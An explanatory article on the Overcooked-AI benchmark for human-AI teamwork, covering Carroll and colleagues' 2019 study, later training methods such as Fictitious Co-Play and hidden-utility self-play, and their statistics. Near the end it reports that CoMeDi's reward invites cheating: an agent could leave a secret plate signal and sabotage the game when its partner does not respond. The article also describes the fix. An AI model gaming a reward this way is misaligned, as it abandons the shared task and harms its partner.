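# Micah Carroll and Overcooked-AI: a test of how well AI agents work with people

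## What is Overcooked-AI, and why was it built?

Overcooked-AI is an open-source computer game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. It is a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Researchers use it to measure how well an AI agent (a program that chooses its own actions) works with a partner, especially a human one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the game and a first set of experiments in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*.

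The success of self-play, a training method in which an agent learns a game by playing it with copies of itself, prompted Carroll and colleagues to build Overcooked-AI. Self-play uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. By 2019, self-play and closely related methods had produced agents that did impressively against human experts at Go, Dota, StarCraft and Quake, even though people play differently from machines and the agents had never met a person in training. Carroll and colleagues suspected that the agents coped because the humans in those games were opponents, and they wanted to know whether the same training would also produce a good teammate.

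### Why an opponent's mistake helps and a partner's hurts

Their argument starts with two game trees, each small enough to work through by hand. In both, the AI chooses left or right, then the human does the same, and the branch they reach has a number.

The first tree is a zero-sum game in which the AI tries to maximize the score and the human tries to minimize it. The AI plans for the worst case. If it goes right, a capable human can hold it to 3 points, and going left looks worse, so it goes right. The AI has wrongly predicted how the human will play, but the human's mistake gives it 7 points, 4 more than it planned for.

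The second tree is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. The AI assumes that the human will help it reach the best branch, worth 8, so it goes left. The human then takes the wrong turn, and both receive 1, the worst possible outcome.

Let u(a, h) be the AI's payoff when it does a and the human replies with h. In the competitive game, the AI picks the a with the highest minimum payoff over all replies, so it gets at least that much whatever the human does. In the common-payoff game, an AI that counts on a perfect partner picks the a with the highest *maximum* payoff over all replies. If the human replies differently, the payoff may be lower, and nothing limits how much lower.

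Mixed teams of humans and AI agents had already played well in Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suggested that the AI players may have been strong enough individually for their teams to do well regardless of the quality of the teamwork. They did not test this in those games, but it explains why they wanted a new game in which coordination would be the hard part.

Besides the problem of human error, agents that train together can settle on an arbitrary convention that works for them but that no outsider would understand. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Agents trained on it learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, but a human partner would take the hint literally.

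Carroll and his colleagues predicted that agents trained only with other AI agents would do much worse with people, and that including human data in the training would help. The 2019 experiments supported both predictions, more strongly with simulated people than with real ones.

### The rules and the five kitchens

The kitchen is a grid of tiles. At every time step, each cook takes one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. For example, a cook can use "interact" to pick up an onion from a dispenser or put it down on an empty counter. Onions and dishes never run out.

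A soup takes three onions. Once they are in a pot, they cook for 20 steps. A player then has to put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. In the 2019 experiments an episode lasted 400 steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups, or one every 40 steps on average.

One soup needs at least nine uses of "interact": six to fetch and drop the onions, and three to take a dish, fill it and serve it. Ten soups account for about 90 of the 800 actions that two cooks have in an episode. Most of the rest is walking and waiting, so the cooks lose a lot of time when they get in each other's way. Both cooks can see the entire kitchen but can't send messages, so each must use the other's movements to work out what the other is about to do.

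Carroll and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of coordinating motion (getting around without colliding) from that of coordinating strategy (agreeing on who does which part of the job). They designed five fixed maps, called layouts, most of which emphasize one of these difficulties.

| Layout | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Motion: the cooks share a confined space and collide very easily |
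| Asymmetric Advantages | Strategy: each cook is better placed for some jobs, and the pair has to divide the work accordingly |
| Coordination Ring | Motion: the cooks must travel between opposite corners of the kitchen without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Strategy: neither cook can serve a soup alone, and collisions are not a problem |
| Counter Circuit | Strategy: the pair does better by passing onions over the counter than by carrying them around, which is not obvious |

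In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the players' strategy can fail even when they never collide. In one scene, the human stands near a finished soup and a dish dispenser, while the AI faces a partly full pot. The kitchen's layout makes the human better placed to load pots and the AI better placed to deliver, so the human should go back for an onion while the AI serves the finished soup. But a person standing next to a soup and dishes will probably reach for a dish. An agent that expects ideal play keeps walking toward its own dish dispenser, so both cooks go to serve the same soup and neither fills the other pot.

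### How researchers measure coordination with strangers

The usual test for private conventions is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) describe the calculation in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. J(a, b) is the average score when agent a takes the first role and agent b the second. Two separate runs produce the pairs (a1, a2) and (b1, b2). The first pair's self-play score is J(a1, a2), and the cross-play score of the two pairs is ½ [J(a1, b2) + J(b1, a2)]. Researchers repeat this over many runs and subtract the average cross-play score from the average self-play score. If the gap is small, the agents do about as well with unfamiliar partners as with the partners they trained with. Wolski and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign of arbitrary conventions. Researchers dispute how far that interpretation holds in Overcooked-AI,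 and the dispute led to a successor game, OvercookedV2.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this gap with a toy example. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score 1 point if they choose the same one. With no way to agree beforehand, they can only guess, and they match one time in ten. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1. A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1.0 in training. Another pair, trained separately, settles on a different one, and when the two pairs swap partners, they score nothing. Choosing at random among the nine gives an average score of 1/9, or about 0.11. The sensible choice for strangers is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. Pairs trained by self-play never settle on it, because they can practice together and score 1.0 with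 another lever.

Hu and colleagues named this problem zero-shot coordination and defined it narrowly. Several designers must build agents independently, agreeing in advance only on a learning rule. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) specify in *Expected Return Symmetries* that the designers cannot even agree on the random seeds that start their training runs, and that they have no recordings of how their future partners behave. Each agent then meets partners that the same rule produced. In practice, most researchers write one program and run it from several seeds, which is a much weaker test than having separate teams write their own. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this shortcut matters by varying the code of one well-known method in a card game. They found almost no difference, with an average of 4.89 within one version of the code and 4.85 across versions. The result is reassuring,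 but it covers only one method and one game, which was not Overcooked-AI.

Ad hoc teamwork is the older and broader idea. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. The teammates can come from anywhere, and may be people or agents trained in an entirely different way. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced the problem in 2005, and Stone and colleagues formally defined it in 2010. Hu and colleagues add that work on ad hoc teamwork usually lets an agent learn about its teammates as they play, whereas a zero-shot agent arrives with a fixed way of playing and no time to revise it.

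Papers often blur the distinction between "ad hoc teamwork" and "zero-shot coordination". *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) treats them as mostly synonymous and notes that researchers disagree about exactly how to define zero-shot coordination. Much of the literature on Overcooked-AI uses "zero-shot coordination" for play with any unseen partner, including humans. Under the strict definition, the original 2019 study does not qualify because its best agents trained on human data, and Hu and colleagues distinguish it from the problem they study for that reason. Agents can score well in cross-play with similar agents and still be poor partners for people, so readers need to know who the partner was to interpret a reported success.

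### Carroll's career and the spread of the benchmark

Micah Carroll was the first author of the 2019 paper. CHAI's notice *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish "Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them"* (2019), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, describes Carroll as an intern there at the time. Carroll went on to a PhD at Berkeley under Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who was also an author of the paper. The doctoral research moved from how an AI should adapt to people to how AI systems, including recommender systems, may change what people want, value and believe. MATS's profile *Micah Carroll*, published by a training program for AI safety researchers, lists Carroll as on leave from the PhD and working on OpenAI's safety team, with interests in AI deception and in the oversight and monitoring of AI systems. Carroll's home page,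 which predates the move to OpenAI, says that Carroll is probably best known for the work on human-AI collaboration and the Overcooked-AI benchmark.

The team made the game easy to reuse. The *Overcooked-AI* page on PyPI links to the code, recordings of people playing together, software for running experiments with human players, and a browser demo where anyone can cook alongside a trained agent. The package can also generate new layouts. The game's rules have loosened a little since 2019, and a soup can now have up to three ingredients.

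The original game runs on an ordinary processor at about 1,900 steps a second, which is slow for reinforcement learning because training takes millions of steps. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, rewrote it for graphics processors. A single copy of their version runs at only about 3,600 steps a second, but 10,000 copies in parallel reach 17 million in total. Those figures are for agents acting at random and not learning, but a full training run with a standard algorithm still took only about a minute. The researchers also recommended the five original layouts, together with two-player Hanabi, as the minimum test for any new zero-shot coordination method.

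In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that over 700 papers had used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination by November 2026. They add that almost all of these papers focus on preparing an agent for a variety of partners and keep the kitchen the same.

With that many methods to compare, the choice of test partner started to matter. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a toolkit that generates partners with distinct habits by rewarding each one for particular game events on top of the normal score. They ranked five training methods with these partners and compared the result with a ranking from human players. On Counter Circuit, the two rankings matched exactly (a correlation of 1.00). The correlation with the human ranking was 0.60 for partners that imitated recorded human play and 0.10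 for ordinary self-play agents. On Coordination Ring, it was 0.90 for both the toolkit's partners and the imitators. With only five methods, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90, so small differences mean little.

Wang and colleagues also found that two of the game's layouts, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, did not separate good methods from bad ones, and even plain self-play did well on them. They took this to mean that the two layouts demand too little cooperation, and added harder ones, some with several recipes, for a total of nine.

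Researchers have since also used the game to test vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that take in images as well as text. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen such models on ten games, including Overcooked. Scores were scaled so that random play earns 0 and a near-perfect player earns 100. The best result in Overcooked was 17.1, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed by 15.6 from OpenAI's o3. Poor perception only partly explains the low scores. o3 scored about 70 out of 100 at recognizing what was in the kitchen, but it predicted another player's next action only 40.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing among six actions. The models date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

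*DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in 20 three-dimensional kitchens based on the idea of the game, some with moving floors or shared equipment. The model receives an overhead picture and names an action and a destination. The game engine moves the cook, and the clock stops while the model generates its response. GPT-6 Astra completed 35% of the orders, a simple hand-written program given the location of everything completed 21.3%, and Claude Opus 5 completed 8.8%. Each model played each kitchen once under these conditions, at a low reasoning setting, so the percentages are rough. One model controls both cooks, so DuoCook tests seeing and scheduling but not how well an agent works with an unfamiliar partner, which was the question Carroll and colleagues started from.

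## Did learning from human play make better partners?

Agents that learned from human play were better partners in most of the five kitchens. The advantage was less clear with real people than with simulated ones, and the statistics for real people depend on which games Carroll and colleagues left out.

### Turning recorded games into simulated cooks

The researchers recruited pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and recorded them playing each layout for about 1,200 time steps. They threw out games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could earn alone (220 points in Cramped Room, for example). This left 12 to 17 games per layout.

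Carroll and colleagues randomly split each layout's games into two halves and trained a separate model on each half by behavior cloning, which trains a neural network to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of −ln π(a|s) over the actions people took, where π(a|s) is the probability the network gives to action a in situation s. The loss is 0 for perfect prediction and ln 6, or about 1.79, for a model that treats all six actions as equally likely.

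One model, trained on half of the data, became the AI's practice partner. The other, trained on the other half, became the human proxy, which took the human's place in testing. This split kept the agent from being tested with the same partner it had practiced with. The test still favored the agent, because both halves of the data came from the same group of players. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the two models were probably more like each other than like a new person.

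About sixteen games is very little data for a neural network, so the researchers made the task easier by describing each situation with 64 hand-picked features. Most are the relative positions of the other cook and the nearest onion, dish, soup, serving area and pot at each stage of filling. The reinforcement learning agents, which could practice for millions of steps, received the whole kitchen tile by tile instead.

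Even with this help, the cloned models sometimes repeated one action forever, for instance when two of them walked into each other. The researchers added a rule that made a model take a random action if it was stuck in the same position for three steps. They also trained five versions of each model and chose one by hand as the practice partner and another as the proxy. They preferred a proxy that scored slightly higher because a copy usually plays a little worse than the person it imitates.

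When paired with copies of themselves, most of the models for Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring scored about as well as an average person. The models for Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit did much worse. Researchers still test agents with behavior-cloned models as stand-ins for people. Zhang and colleagues did so in 2026, but they also tested their agents with 73 people.

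### Practicing with a cloned partner

Once the practice partner is fixed, a two-player game becomes a one-player game. Let T(s′|s, a, h) be the probability that the kitchen moves from state s to state s′ when the AI does a and the human does h. From the AI's point of view, the partner is just another part of the kitchen:

P(s′|s, a) = Σₕ π(h|s) · T(s′|s, a, h)

Here π is the cloned model, and the sum runs over the six actions it might take. Carroll and colleagues then trained an agent in this one-player game with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The 2019 paper calls this human-model-trained agent PPO_BC. It learns whatever earns the most soup alongside someone who plays like the clone, rather than learning to imitate people.

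In most layouts, training an agent with the clone from the start didn't work. A competent clone can make soup by itself, so the agents tended to let it do all the work. The researchers therefore had the agent learn to cook through self-play first, then gradually replaced the copy of itself with the clone. The changeover ran from step 500,000 to step 3 million in Cramped Room, and from step 1 million to step 7 million in Asymmetric Advantages. Forced Coordination needed no self-play phase because neither cook can score there without the other.

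The main comparisons were with agents trained through self-play and population-based training. In population-based training, several agents train with one another, and altered copies of the best agent replace the worst. The population had only three agents, which may have limited the method's performance. Carroll and colleagues also tested the cloned practice partner as a player, to see whether imitation alone would be enough.

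### How the agents did with a simulated person

Each agent played 400-step games with the human proxy. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents of the same type, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the imitator. The agent trained with a human model did much better than both.

An agent could score low with the proxy because the proxy itself plays slowly. To separate bad teamwork from a weak teammate, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the proxy used in the test. Its score estimates how well any agent could do with that partner. The gold standard scored lower than self-play agents did with each other, so the proxy's limitations explain part of the loss. But self-play agents paired with the proxy scored well below the gold standard, and the proxy's slowness can't explain that gap. The agent trained with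 a human model came closer, and its remaining gap reflects the difference between the clone it trained with and the proxy it met in the test.

The researchers ran a parallel test with planners, which search for a good sequence of actions instead of learning from practice. Planning took so much computation that they could test it on only two layouts. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, carried out its own first step, checked what the partner had done, and planned again. It beat the reinforcement learning agents when paired with itself but scored far below the gold standard when paired with the proxy. Much of the drop seemed to come from timing, because the plan was based on a partner who moves with perfect efficiency, and people are much slower.

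A second planner used a model of the partner to predict each move. It did well when that model was the exact proxy, but often earned little or nothing when it was the practice clone. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had removed all randomness, so the planner and its partner each always chose the same action in the same situation. If the planner mispredicted the partner and the kitchen returned to an earlier state, both cooks repeated the same loop of actions until the game ended. Carroll and colleagues state in their abstract that the planning result holds only with the exact human model. The failure is weak evidence against inexact models in general, though, because a little randomness might have broken the loops, and the reinforcement learning agent coped after practicing with an equally inexact model.

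### The test with sixty people

The user study had 60 participants from Mechanical Turk, aged 20 to 59. Each participant played all five layouts in a fixed order with only one type of agent (self-play, population-trained or human-model-trained).

| Layout | Human games kept | Cloned models, paired with themselves | Human-model-trained agent with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | Mostly near the human average | Beat both rivals and human pairs |
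| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | Mostly near the human average | Beat both rivals and human pairs from one starting position; from the other, it left most of the work to its partner |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | Mostly near the human average | Beat both rivals and human pairs |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | Well below | No clear advantage |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | Well below | No clear advantage |

The pattern in the table makes sense if the benefit depends on the quality of the human model. Practicing with the clone helped in kitchens where it played like a person, but in the others it prepared the agent for a partner unlike real people. Carroll and colleagues favored this explanation but offered it as speculation, and five kitchens are too few to test it.

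An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, found that the type of agent affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the human-model-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). The study did not include an agent that only imitated people. Carroll and colleagues argued that such an agent would also have scored lower than theirs in the kitchens where theirs outscored human pairs, because an imitator rarely outperforms the people it learned from.

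These p-values are probably too low. The 224 in the test is far larger than the number of participants, so the analysis must have counted several games by the same person as separate observations. Those games aren't independent, because someone who is quick in one kitchen is likely to be quick in the next. The sample is also small, with 20 people per agent.

The bigger problem is that Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games after inspecting the recordings by hand, or roughly one in seven if everyone played each layout once. Some of these games ended early, or the person never moved. In many others, the person mostly watched the AI or got in its way. Participants knew they were playing with an AI, and the researchers suspected that some were trying to find out what would make it fail.

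The removals were spread fairly evenly across the three agents (15 population-trained, 11 self-play and 15 human-model-trained), so they don't look like an attempt to favor one. But a person may stop cooperating because the agent is a frustrating partner, and dropping those games hides part of what the study was meant to measure. With the uncooperative games restored, the human-model-trained agent's advantage over self-play was just short of significance (p = .06), while its advantage over population-based training held (p < .01). The overall effect also weakened, to F(2,250) = 4.10, for which the paper reports p < .01, though the correct value is about .018. Restoring the games changed the average scores little and mainly added noise.

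After the user study, the researchers found better training settings and reran the simulations with them, but they didn't repeat the study. The participants therefore played with earlier versions of the agents, which may explain some of the difference between the simulated and human results.

The paper's reviewers for the NeurIPS conference noticed some of this. One pointed out that the error bars were clearly separated in only two kitchens and wanted larger studies. Another asked whether the fixed order of layouts let people improve as they went along. It probably did, which makes comparisons between kitchens less reliable, but it shouldn't bias the comparison between agents, since all three groups played in the same order. This reviewer also objected that researchers in human-robot interaction already knew not to assume an optimal human. Carroll and colleagues agree in the paper, and present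 their contribution as testing the point for deep reinforcement learning.

Stronger evidence came two years later from a different team, for one kitchen. In *Interaction Flexibility in Artificial Agents Teaming with Humans*, Nalepka, Gregory-Dunsmore and colleagues (2021) tested the original self-play and human-model-trained agents in a version of Coordination Ring with added rubbish bins. They analyzed 42 psychology students, each of whom played three two-minute rounds with both agents, so differences in skill between students would not favor either agent. The students served 10.29 soups per round with the human-model-trained agent and 7.57 with the self-play agent (p < .001). They also preferred working with the human-model-trained agent, rating it 16.9 on a scale from 5 to 25, against 11.2 for the self-play agent. The result is convincing for Coordination Ring, but that was one of the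 kitchens where the 2019 agent had already done best.

### What the better partners did differently

In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents used only the top pot, but people used both. A self-play agent would wait at the top pot for its partner to deliver a soup while the partner was busy filling the bottom one. The agent trained with a human model used whichever pot suited the situation.

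In Coordination Ring, a self-play or population-trained agent usually relied on traffic running in one direction for each part of the job. People have no such preference, so they and the agent collided until the person gave way. The agent trained with a human model was more flexible. When carrying onions, it tended to go around the ring in whichever direction the human had chosen, but when carrying a dish to a pot, it took the shorter path even with a person in the way.

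Carroll and colleagues described these habits from watching games, and Nalepka and colleagues tried to measure them. They recorded each cook's position, direction and held item at every step, found every moment when both cooks returned to an earlier combination of these, and calculated the percentage of those repeats that belonged to a longer repeated sequence. A high percentage means that the pair is stuck in a routine. It was 73.3% with the self-play agent and 66.0% with the agent trained with a human model. Standing still also counts as repetition, and both cooks were idle more often with the self-play agent (28% of the time, against about 20%), but the difference remained when the researchers left out the idle moments (79.1% against 73.3%).

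People adapted as well. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone was standing in it. Human players noticed this within a game and learned to stay clear, which the proxy can't do. Carroll and colleagues guessed that the advantage shrank with real people because they compensated for the weakest agents. A team can therefore score well even with a bad agent if the human does all the adjusting.

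Training with a human model gave the agent no experience of partners who learn during a game, because the model did not. The agent also wasn't robust to every human habit. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which introduced the successor game, reports that all the released 2019 agents stall in Cramped Room when a person leaves plates on several counters.

The clone may have helped because it was less predictable than a copy of the agent, and so led the agent into more varied situations, rather than because it was human-like. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and these observations don't rule it out.

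### Better human models from less data

Because the clones were weak in two kitchens, the obvious next step was to get more out of the same small amount of human data. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, proposed changing the human model's starting weights. A neural network normally starts with random weights, which amounts to assuming that people act at random until the data shows otherwise. In most tasks, people are much closer to optimal than to random. So the researchers trained an agent by self-play, copied its weights into the human model, and then trained that model on human play. The model could already make soup, so it needed the human data only to learn how people fall short of optimal play.

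They also wanted one model for many kitchens. The self-play agent practiced on about 1.5 million layouts from roughly 10¹³ possible maps, each seven tiles by five. The human data covered just 40 layouts, with one 400-step game on each. Counting both cooks, that gives 32,000 steps, or 800 per kitchen. In 2019, each cloned model had about 18,000 steps for a single kitchen, plus the hand-picked features. The new model had to work from the full game state, a grid of 26 × 7 × 5 numbers.

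The "human" in these experiments was a program that picked the easiest next task, planned a path, and had a 50% chance of standing still at each step. Real players in the recordings waited about 55% of the time, mostly because the game runs too fast for them to do something useful at every step.

Under these conditions, plain behavior cloning failed completely. The cloned model never delivered a soup when paired with itself in five new kitchens. A model that started from self-play delivered soups at a rate much closer to that of the simulated human. Yet the two models were nearly the same by the usual measure of prediction. The plain clone had a loss of 1.60 on new data, and the improved model had a loss of 1.70, or 1.61 in a variant that retrained only the last layer of the network. All three are only a little better than the 1.79 of blind guessing. About half of all actions are waits, so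 the plain clone lowered its loss by overpredicting waiting, but it then waited too much to finish a soup. A good prediction score is therefore poor evidence that a model will behave like a person.

Yang and colleagues then trained AI partners with each of these human models and tested them with the simulated human. The partners trained with the improved models scored highest in almost all five kitchens, sometimes by slim margins. Those trained with the plain clone did worse than self-play agents. This qualifies the 2019 result. Practicing with a model of human play helps if the model is good enough, but otherwise it can be better to assume the partner plays perfectly.

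However, the choice of simulated human favored the method. The simulated human planned sensibly and paused half the time, so it was close to a slower optimal player, which is almost exactly what the method's starting point assumes. Two other simulated humans, both with noisier movements and choices, gave similar results in preliminary tests, but the researchers didn't test the method with real people.

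A different weakness is that one clone averages over people who play in different ways, and newer imitation methods address this. The imitator in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) first generates a short internal description of what the player is trying to do, then chooses actions to fit it. In Overcooked, these imitators scored higher with human proxies than those from other behavior cloning methods.

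## Can an agent learn to work with people without human data?

An agent can learn to work with people without human data, at least in the five original kitchens. Two years after the first Overcooked-AI experiments, a team at DeepMind trained an agent that had never seen a person play. It served more soup with human partners than an agent trained with a model of human play did. Strouse, McKee and colleagues argued in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) that a good partner needs practice with a wide variety of teammates, all of which can be AI agents. They also wanted to avoid the cost and privacy concerns of recording people.

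### Ninety-six frozen partners

Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages. In the first, the researchers trained 32 agents through self-play, each from a different random seed and for a billion steps. They saved copies of every agent at regular intervals and kept three per agent: the untrained network, the finished agent, and the copy whose score was closest to half the final score. This gave them a pool of 96 partners.

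In the second stage, a new agent plays each episode with a partner drawn at random from the pool. Only the new agent learns. If J(π, πᵢ) is the average score of the new agent π with partner πᵢ, training maximizes

(1/96) Σᵢ J(π, πᵢ)

The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adjust to them. Its network includes a memory, which lets it respond to what its partner has done so far in the episode.

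Different seeds produce different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around Coordination Ring. A self-play agent only has to learn one of these, but an agent that meets partners of both types does better if it can follow either. The saved copies, or checkpoints, add differences in skill, from an expert down to a beginner that acts nearly at random. They require no extra training, because every agent passes through these stages as it learns.

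To find out how much the checkpoints matter, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the 32 finished partners. The table shows average deliveries per 540-step game across the five kitchens.

| Test partner | FCP | FCP without checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied design and skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The last row is the least surprising, since FCP had practiced with untrained partners. The first row matters more, because no agent in the pool had learned from human play. One likely reason for the difference is that people spend much of the game standing still. Fully trained self-play agents rarely do, so an agent that has practiced only with them has little experience of a partner who pauses.

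The number of seeds mattered less. With the human proxy, the FCP agent made 8.4 deliveries when the pool came from 4 self-play agents, 9.1 with 8, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32. Larger pools hardly helped (10.4 with 64 and 10.8 with 128). Even the smallest pool, with 12 frozen partners, gave much better results than 32 fully trained ones, so in these kitchens varying the partners' skill helped more than including a large number of conventions.

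### The test with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with agents trained by every method, in random order. Participants earned ten cents per soup. After every two games, they said which of their last two partners they preferred.

Teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with the self-play agent, the human-model-trained agent, or an agent from a population of 32 that trained together (p < .001 for each). The analysis included a term for each participant, which avoids the 2019 study's apparent mistake of treating one person's games as independent.

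The preferences were less decisive. Participants clearly preferred the FCP agent to the self-play agent (p < .001), but its advantage over the human-model-trained agent was only just significant (p = .047). They also preferred the human-model-trained agent to the population-trained one (p = .003), although the two delivered similar numbers of soups, so the score doesn't measure everything people care about in a partner.

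In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent split its work between the pots slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly favored one pot. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the FCP agent also spent more time moving than the other agents did, which suggests that it got stuck behind its partner less often.

The study shows that an agent can work well with people without human data, although a reader might have concluded otherwise from the 2019 paper. It also confirms that paper's main result, because the agent trained with a human model again beat the self-play agent, both with the human proxy and with people (p < .001). It gives some support to Carroll and colleagues' suspicion that their clone had helped by adding variety, not by being human-like.

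Whether FCP is better than learning from people in general is harder to say, because the two studies differed in many ways.

| | Carroll and colleagues | Strouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the population baseline | 3 | 32 |
| What the learning agent sees | The whole kitchen, tile by tile | A picture of the 7 × 7 tiles around it |
| Agents trained | One per kitchen | One for all five kitchens |
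| Learning algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Game software | The original | A reimplementation, probably not exact |
| Steps per minute with people | 400 | 300 |
| Recorded human games per kitchen | 12 to 17 | 5 |

Most of these changes affected all the agents in the 2021 study equally, so they make it hard to compare scores between the two papers but don't favor FCP. The last change does favor FCP, because only the agent trained with a human model depended on the recordings. That agent also practiced with a single clone, while FCP had 96 partners, so the experiment changed both the number of partners and where they came from. Strouse and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches, and cited earlier work in which training with several clones made agents more robust, but they didn't test this with people.

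FCP also used human data, though indirectly. The agent never trained on human play, but the researchers chose the pool size based on scores with the human proxy, which they had built from recorded human games.

### What if the partner prefers tomatoes?

The finished agents in an FCP pool have all learned to maximize the score, and the checkpoints are less skilled versions of them. A person may have habits that none of these agents have. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen called Distant Tomato to show why this matters.

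Players in Distant Tomato can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Both soups earn 20 points, but the tomatoes are farther away, so onion soup is the better choice. A soup that mixes the two earns nothing. When Yu and colleagues ran FCP here, every agent in the pool learned to cook only onions, and so did the agent that trained with them. If its partner started a tomato soup, the FCP agent added onions and ruined the soup. With a scripted partner that always put tomatoes in the pot, the FCP agent averaged 15.6 points, less than one soup per game.

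Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play, adds partners with goals of their own. During the first stage, one player in each pair maximizes the normal score, while the other maximizes a hidden reward:

R(s, a₁, a₂) = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂)

Here φ records which events, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, occur when the players take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s. The weights w determine how much each event adds to or subtracts from the player's reward. A player with a large positive weight on tomatoes learns to seek them out even if this lowers the team's score.

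The researchers drew weights at random, trained 36 of these biased players, and kept the 18 that differed most in how often they caused each event. They added 18 ordinary score-maximizing partners at various stages of training, then trained the final agent with the whole pool to earn the normal game score. The final agent averaged 277.9 points with the scripted tomato partner, compared with 23.3 for the best of the three rival methods.

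Yu and colleagues also proved that any fixed way of playing is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward, meaning that neither player could increase their own reward by changing strategy alone. In principle, then, hidden rewards can represent any human habit. But the proof doesn't cover people who adapt during a game, and it allows far more complicated rewards than a weighted list of events. Choosing the events and weights also requires knowledge of the game. In Distant Tomato, the possible weights for picking up a tomato were 0, 10 and 20, so the researchers had built a preference for picking up tomatoes into the pool before they tested it.

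The test with people is better evidence. Yu and colleagues divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as high as possible. The volunteers clearly preferred the hidden-utility agent. In a kitchen called Many Orders, which has three pots and three recipes, it averaged 382.5 points, while its rivals averaged between 316.8 and 323.5. It took 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, which the others mostly left unused.

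In Distant Tomato, the hidden-utility agent was the only one that ever correctly added a tomato to a person's unfinished tomato soup. Preparing for unusual partners lowered its score with ordinary ones only slightly. When people chose onions, it averaged 340.3 points, compared with 343.7 for FCP. Among the three original kitchens that Yu and colleagues tested, hidden-utility self-play was significantly better with people only in Counter Circuit. In the other two, all the methods did about equally well. The hidden-utility agent's advantage therefore depends on whether people have a real choice about how to play in a kitchen.

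### Other ways to vary the partners

A more direct way to get a varied pool is to reward agents for acting differently from one another. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) average the action probabilities of all the agents in the pool to get π̄. An agent that takes action a in state s receives a bonus of −α log π̄(a|s), where α scales the bonus. The bonus is large when the agents rarely take that action on average. The final agent then trains with agents from the pool, and more often meets the partners it does badly with.

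Yu and colleagues tested this method with a human proxy in Counter Circuit, where it scored about 109 points to FCP's 96. They left out the extra practice with difficult partners because in their version it lowered the score to about 94. The best score they found in earlier papers for the same test was about 55, so careful implementation mattered much more than the choice between these two methods.

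Agents can also take different actions without having different strategies. For instance, two cooks may walk to the same pot by different routes and still work together perfectly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) measures difference by whether agents fail when paired. Its method, CoMeDi, builds conventions one at a time and rewards each new one for scoring well with itself and badly with the earlier convention it works best with.

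This creates an incentive to cheat. An agent can put a plate in an odd place as a secret signal and stop working if its partner doesn't respond. It then scores badly with other conventions without having a new strategy. To prevent this, CoMeDi starts some practice games with a random mixture of moves from the agent's usual partner and from a partner with an earlier convention. It then switches to the usual partner without warning and rewards the agent for playing well from there. An agent that sabotages the game after a missed signal loses points in these games.

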